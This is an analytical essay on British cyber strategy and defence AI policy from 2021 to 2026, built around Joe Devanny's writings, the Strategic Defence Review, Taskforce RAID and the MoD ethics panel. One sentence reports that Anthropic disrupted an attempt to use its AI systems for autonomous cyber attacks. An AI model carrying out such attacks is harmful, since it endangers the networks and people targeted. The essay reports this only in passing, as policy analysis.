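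The paper had little direct evidence of how other governments had reacted. Dwyer supplied some after the 2024 election, in RUSI's *Reflecting on Cyber Power*. He cited a Foreign Office report which found that Britain had struggled to persuade "middle-ground" states, those aligned with neither the West nor its rivals. These states worried about the militarisation of cyberspace and about their own sovereignty. British diplomats had kept using the older language at the UN. Dwyer still credited cyber power with changing how departments organised their work, but called it an elitist idea, handed down by a small, well-connected circle. He thought a more democratic version would address problems that citizens experience, such as online fraud.

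### The 2025 assessment

When Devanny returned to the subject in Lawfare in December 2025, the government had promised a new strategy by the end of the year. He thought paying for the existing strategy was the bigger problem. In 2022 the Conservative government had set a target to harden the public sector against cyber attack by 2025. A national audit found that the government had missed the target and had fallen far short in replacing or repairing old computer systems and in recruiting specialists. Old systems are a particular danger because their makers may no longer issue security fixes, so a flaw that criminals discover can stay open for years.

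This is the best-supported part of his case, because auditors had checked results against a promise with a deadline. Ministers soon accepted the point. They told the UK Parliament in January 2026 that government had to do "far more", and announced over £210 million and a new Government Cyber Unit to hold departments to account. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) still warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed.

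Devanny also asked whether deterrence was the right aim for every kind of cyber threat. The government had admitted in its 2022 strategy that Britain's approach did not seem to have changed attackers' calculations much. A ransomware gang under Russian protection has little to fear from British courts, and a foreign intelligence service may be willing to accept retaliation. Against such threats, Devanny wanted more resilience, so that attacks do less damage, and more continuous disruption of the attackers' networks. Yet he also wanted the next strategy to advertise Britain's ability to deter by punishment. These positions are compatible if deterrence suits some adversaries and not others, but he does not say which adversaries it suits.

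Others are less cautious. *Towards a British Approach to Cyber Campaigning*, a WiredGov commentary, rejects deterrence as the basis of British strategy and calls for continuous offensive operations. It responds to Lord Sedwill, who had told a parliamentary hearing that resilience would not be enough without "an offensive element to deterrence". Devanny's position is somewhere between the two, though he gives more weight to resilience than either.

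Devanny was concerned about the 40 percent cut to the aid budget partly because of its effect on cyber diplomacy. Britain pays for training and advice that help other countries protect their networks, and this is much of what it can offer the states it wants to win over. In 2023 he and Dwyer had suggested that Britain promote itself as a partner, but two years later the government was cutting the budget that helped to make it one. Devanny could not say how much of the cut would fall on cyber work, and urged parliamentary committees to find out.

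The private sector owns most of Britain's critical infrastructure and writes the software it runs on, so its security depends heavily on what the law requires of companies. Devanny welcomed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers more critical infrastructure than existing law, but noted that its provisions would not take effect until at least 2027. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that nobody now expects enforcement before 2028, although officials had finished the core provisions in 2022. The government does not know how many attacks take place, because many victims have no duty to report them. Devanny judged fifteen years of gradual tightening "too slow, insufficiently ambitious, and not robust enough".

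He partly blames a lack of political interest. No party has developed its own view of cyber strategy, so the strategy's direction goes uncontested "by default". The Record's *Launch of UK's National Cyber Action Plan delayed amid Labour leadership crisis* (2026) gives two examples. During the 2024 election campaign, a ransomware attack on a pathology company forced London hospitals to cancel operations, and neither main party discussed it in any detail. In September 2025, an attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, costing the economy an estimated £1.9 billion. That same month, the government postponed introducing the bill because of a cabinet reshuffle. Tim Stevens told The Record that politicians treat cyber as "low politics", and that a minister who makes an issue of it will get the blame if the problem persists.

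### One strategy or several?

Earlier in 2025, in a RUSI collection on the next strategy, Prince had urged the government to drop "cyber power", a term he found militaristic and slightly bombastic. He thought it had distracted ministers from resilience. He wanted the new strategy to cover only security and resilience, and the government to handle offensive operations separately. Devanny took up part of this argument in Lawfare, where he wrote that a company looking for its legal obligations should not have to leaf through pages about Britain's vision of itself as a responsible, democratic cyber power.

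He therefore proposed separate documents for different readers. The Foreign Office could write an international cyber strategy, as the US State Department had done under Joe Biden. The Home Office could write one on cybercrime, considering whether Britain can afford more operations like the takedown of the LockBit ransomware group and how to pressure countries that shelter criminals. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could lead on resilience at home. In the RUSI collection he had also suggested merging the cyber teams of twelve regional organised crime units into the National Crime Agency to do more without new money.

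Separate documents would be easier to read and act on, but they could also let three departments pursue different policies. Devanny argues that officials can coordinate the work privately without publishing a single catch-all strategy. This requires a centre of government strong enough to make departments cooperate, and he has spent much of his career explaining how easily Britain loses that strength.

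### The successor to the 2022 strategy

The promised strategy did not appear in 2025. By April 2026 ministers had renamed it the National Cyber Action Plan. In *Cybersecurity*, a parliamentary answer, the security minister said that the "business-first" plan would come out that summer (Jarvis, 2026). Officials were about to launch it in July, but Starmer's resignation delayed it. They missed another date in mid-November, and in late November were aiming for 9 December. Members of a House of Lords committee had just said that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks.

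Devanny wrote his article before the change of name, and he can't assess the plan until ministers publish it. What officials and journalists have disclosed matches some of his advice. He expected ministers to put the domestic audience first, and they have. He wanted them to concentrate on carrying out commitments, and Alexander Martin's sources say the critical details will be in a timetable for implementation. The October 2026 budget also set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a system for finding and fixing weaknesses in government and infrastructure networks.

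The plan will reportedly have three parts, on threat, growth and resilience, so it looks less like the short resilience document Prince had in mind. People familiar with it expect it to draw on a lecture in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, spoke of defending individual organisations, hardening the shared systems between them and taking offensive action against adversaries. Devanny would probably welcome the offensive action, since he did not want resilience to crowd out the NCF's work.

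The government has also produced a separate document for the public sector, the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026, which fits Devanny's preference for several documents written for different readers. But in RUSI's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* (2026), the researcher Joe Jarnecki asked "who is this for?" and why officials had published an implementation plan they could have kept internal. Neither plan is the international strategy that Devanny wanted from the Foreign Office.

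Ministers have moved more slowly towards compulsion than he hoped. They describe a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge as a central pillar of the national plan. Companies that sign it promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join an NCSC warning service and require basic security certificates from their suppliers. In 2027, ministers plan to legislate on ransomware, with proposals that include compulsory reporting by all victims, and to consult on who should be liable for cyber breaches.

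## Defence technology and AI: from the Integrated Review to the 2025 Strategic Defence Review

British governments have written strategies for AI in defence, much as they have for cyber security, but Devanny has said little about the AI strategies. His main contribution on defence technology is a June 2025 article on how the SDR dealt with cyber operations, and he has made two short remarks about AI in cyber forces. His broader criticism is that governments write strategies more readily than they carry them out. This is also relevant to the MoD's plans for AI, although he has not made that connection himself.

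### The 2022 strategy and its ethical policy

In the Integrated Review of 2021, Boris Johnson's government set out to make Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030, with AI at the centre. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) published its plan for defence, the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, in 2022. The strategy's four objectives were to prepare the armed forces and the MoD for AI, adopt it quickly and widely, support British companies that could supply it, and influence how other countries develop it.

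The MoD already had more than 200 research programmes involving AI. In a May 2021 exercise, British soldiers used machine-learning software to process information about the terrain and help plan operations. The MoD reported that the software worked much faster than the human team and produced results at least as good. But officials admitted that much of the ministry's data was badly organised or thrown away, and that defence risked a severe shortage of AI skills. They promised a skills framework and new career paths, and raised the possibility of extra pay for specialists.

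They also said there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". One unit would set policy, a new Defence AI Centre would lead on research and technical questions, and each part of defence would pursue the uses most relevant to it. This division of work suited a technology with uses from payroll to missile defence, but it left nobody clearly responsible if the whole effort fell behind.

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a companion policy, dealt with ethics and law. The MoD did not rule out AI in weapons, but it required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person could supervise the weapon as it operates, or only set limits in advance on what it can do. The MoD gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which might need defences that fire faster than a sailor could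 react. Officials would decide case by case how much human control was enough.

The MoD wrote five ethical principles to go with the policy, after consulting more than 100 experts and a new AI Ethics Advisory Panel. It turned these into more detailed directives in 2024, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Each major defence organisation has since appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, the UK Defence Journal reported in *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

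### What the SDR recommended

The external reviewers who wrote the SDR wanted the armed forces to use far more AI and autonomy. The House of Lords Library notes that under the proposals, the army, navy and air force would each operate a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment.

Their most ambitious technical recommendation was a digital targeting web, a network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons. If a drone spotted an artillery battery, for example, the network would combine its pictures with satellite images and other intelligence. A commander could then choose to attack with a missile, an aircraft or a cyber operation from any of the services. General Sir Richard Barrons, one of the reviewers, told MPs in July 2026 that AI would manage the data and help with "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems", under human supervision. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the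 Minab school bombing*, by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against military drones, quotes his evidence. Computer Weekly reported that John Healey, the defence secretary who announced the web, said similar technology had helped Ukraine find and attack Russian troops in early 2022.

A network of this kind depends on its security and its access to radio frequencies, which an enemy will try to jam. The reviewers therefore treated cyber operations and the electromagnetic spectrum as one domain. They found "pockets of excellence" across defence that risked adding up to less than the sum of their parts, and recommended a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command (CyberEM Command) to bring them together.

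### Devanny on the SDR

Devanny had sent evidence to the reviewers in 2024. In RUSI's *Cyber and the Strategic Defence Review*, which appeared nine days after the SDR, he compared his advice with the result. He had made three main points:

- the review was an opportunity to learn from the experience of setting up and running the NCF
- defence should handle cyber more coherently as a whole, including offence, defence, its workforce and its dealings with allies
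- the reviewers should consider how well Britain's language of "responsible, democratic cyber power" had worked

The reviewers mostly took up the second point, through CyberEM Command. They said the command would coordinate how the rest of defence works with the NCF and requests operations from it, but would not conduct offensive cyber operations itself. Devanny called this "entirely sensible". He thought it natural for a defence review to concentrate on other parts of cyber, since defence only part-owns the NCF. A second offensive organisation would also have competed with the NCF for the same scarce specialists.

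But a clearer way to request operations from the NCF does not settle which ones it should carry out. Devanny found it "slightly disappointing" that the reviewers did not say more about this or about responsible, democratic cyber power. The reviewers wanted defence to be more "proactive" in cyberspace and borrowed the language of American scholars who favour persistent operations and keeping the initiative. Devanny took this to mean that Britain would act against hostile hackers as well as strengthen its own networks, but the reviewers left readers to make "educated guesses" about the details.

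He also noted that the Strategic Defence Review left out "hunt forward" operations, in which a country sends specialists to search an ally's networks for intruders, with the ally's consent. CyberEM Command was to lead on liaison with allies, but Devanny pointed out that cooperation on cyber defence involves much more than liaison. He thought the command should make its partnership with industry and the cyber reserve a top priority, because civilians have more of the relevant expertise.

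Devanny defended the reviewers against some of their critics, who had complained about a lack of political will, the difficulty of implementation and the vagueness of the government's spending plans. He answered that these were matters for ministers. The government had chosen a narrow defence review, and the terms of reference had recognised that some problems would extend beyond it. A new cyber strategy, or private work within government, could deal with the NCF's wider role.

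This excuses some of the gaps better than others. A defence review could not decide how often the NCF should pursue ransomware gangs, because that decision also involves the Foreign Office, the Home Office and the agencies. But the NCF also supports military operations, and the reviewers could have described what the armed forces would need from it in a war with Russia without deciding anything for other departments.

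Danny Steed, in the Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare*, agreed with Devanny but thought he had understated the problem. In 2021 Steed had warned of a "conceptual black hole in British strategic thought" if the government did not explain what the NCF was for. Four years later he thought neither the Integrated Review nor the NCF's own 2023 paper had filled it. He accepted that cyber is wider than defence, but he saw the SDR as the latest in a series of failures to explain the NCF's purpose, a question Devanny was content to leave for the next strategy.

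Steed was more positive about the targeting web, although he thought it revived an old idea. In the 1990s the American admiral William Owens had proposed joining intelligence, command and precision weapons in a "system of systems". Steed thought cyber security was now essential to making such a system work.

In November 2025 the MoD acted on the recommendation for a new command by establishing the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, which had more than 500 personnel by the following summer. The MoD's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allots £2.5 billion over four years to this area. In line with the SDR, the plan describes the force as commanding defensive cyber operations. But it also discusses using cyber capabilities to disrupt an enemy's command networks, and gives the force "a central role in delivering these effects". The same chapter does not mention the NCF. A year after Devanny's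 article, the MoD had made the boundary between the two organisations less clear.

### His two remarks on AI

Devanny's first remark, in the RUSI article, concerns the future use of offensive cyber operations. He wrote that the reviewers did not treat this subject systematically, although they alluded to the potential for integrating AI further into cyber operations.

The second is a parenthetical remark in his December 2025 article for Lawfare. After noting the rise in recruitment targets for Britain's offensive cyber force, Devanny added that AI "could affect future workforce planning and operational models". He referred to a report by the AI company Anthropic, which had disrupted an attempt to use its systems for autonomous cyber attacks.

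Devanny did not say whether AI would let the NCF manage with fewer people or require different people. The MoD has not settled this for defence as a whole either. In 2022 it said that it would not "simplistically assume" that AI reduces the need for staff, and in June 2026 it was still promising to work out what mix of people it will need as automation increases. Devanny does not appear to have published anything on the Defence AI Strategy or on Britain's wider technology ambitions.

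### Has the ministry carried out its AI strategy?

In the Lawfare article, Devanny identified a recurring problem in cyber policy. Building skills and replacing old systems takes many years, but ministers work to an electoral timetable and want results to announce. It is hard to keep up "sustained, patient commitment" as ministers and governments change. He was writing only about cyber security, but his argument can also be tested against defence AI.

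At a Commons Defence Committee hearing on defence AI, the chair told the minister that witnesses had strongly described a "say-do gap" in the MoD. The chair listed many bodies and strategies, including a skills framework that had been promised but not yet delivered, and asked how anyone was measuring progress. This is weaker evidence than the national audit Devanny used in his cyber article, because the chair was summarising witnesses' opinions.

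On 10 June 2026, Healey and four senior officials and officers wrote to everyone in defence. Their letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), called for an "urgent and decisive step change". The 2022 strategy had also called for a step change, and several of the MoD's new commitments resemble its earlier ones.

| Subject | Promise in 2022 | Promise in June 2026 |
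|---|---|---|
| Skills | Write an AI skills framework and require senior leaders to understand AI | Update the defence skills framework and encourage all staff to use existing AI training within a year |
| Data | Break down digital silos and set common standards | Speed up work on a shared data network and connect the main personnel and finance databases |
| Exercises | Include AI throughout training and exercises | Include AI in all major exercises |
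| Procurement | Buy faster and give smaller firms more opportunities | Look to create a faster system with less friction for small British firms |
| Ethics | Put the new ethical principles into practice | Develop a legal and ethical framework for using AI |

Despite this repetition, the MoD did act during the four years. It issued directives, appointed people to oversee them and built up the Defence AI Centre. Some plans needed rewriting anyway because the technology changed greatly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the strategy. But new AI models did not cause the MoD's problems with data and skills, which it had already recognised in 2022.

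Events that month also supported what Devanny had written about ministers. According to the industry association techUK (2026), the government originally intended to publish the Defence Investment Plan, which sets out how it will pay for the SDR, in autumn 2025. The plan came out on 30 June 2026. By then Healey, who had signed the letter less than three weeks earlier, was no longer defence secretary. His successor, Dan Jarvis, reminded MPs that Healey had been unable to support an earlier version of the plan (Jarvis, *Defence Investment Plan*). The prime minister changed the following month.

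The plan lists £300 million over four years for four AI projects, about 0.1% of the £298 billion the government intends to spend on defence in that time. Total spending on AI is much higher, because AI is also part of the £1.8 billion targeting web and the £5 billion programme for drones and other autonomous systems, but the plan does not show how much higher. According to *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026), the army used the targeting web in an exercise in May 2026. The MoD does not expect the web to reach full operating capability until between 2030 and 2035. From July 2027 the MoD must report to Parliament every year on progress against the plan. These reports would meet part of the committee chair's complaint if they covered what the AI projects have achieved as well as what they have cost.

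The largest change since 2022 is in who is responsible for delivering AI. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID) reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and has £100 million of its own funding. It will work in sprints of six to nine months on four problems: combining intelligence from many sources, understanding the electromagnetic environment, automating military planning and controlling swarms of drones. The taskforce depends on the chief's attention, much as the NSC depends on the prime minister's, and may weaken under a successor with other interests. It also covers only a small part of what the MoD promised in its letter. The rest still depends on each area of defence writing and following its own plan.

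### The ethics panel

Drone Wars reported that Taskforce RAID gets some of its speed from "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". At about the same time, the MoD was changing its outside advice on ethics. Its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which included academics, industry figures and campaigners, could not make decisions or block a project. According to the MoD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February, and the government had published the SDR in between. Members asked to meet more often and called it a "missed opportunity" that the SDR's reviewers had not sufficiently recognised the MoD's responsibility for shaping the laws and norms on military AI.

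At the same meeting, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute discussed software that helps commanders choose targets. Such a system may misidentify a civilian as a fighter, but the error causes harm only if a person believes the result and acts on it. Blanchard therefore argued that safety depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the system's output.

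Less than three months later, on 28 February 2026, an American missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 157 people. The school had once been part of a military site. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system. According to the Drone Wars article, American officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. The Pentagon has not published its own findings, and Maven's maker, Palantir, says people remain responsible for choosing targets. If the officials are right, a human approved the strike without the kind of check Blanchard had described. The British targeting web is also meant to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, so its users will face similar pressure.

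Drone Wars reports that the MoD has replaced the ethics panel with a new AI Expert Advisory Group. The Defence Investment Plan mentions the new group as a source of outside expertise but does not say that it replaces anything, and in August 2026 an MoD web page still described the panel as part of the ministry's work. The MoD has separately promised new policies on the responsible use of AI. The panel had no formal powers and met infrequently, which had always limited its influence. But it published its minutes, so the public could read its criticism of the SDR.
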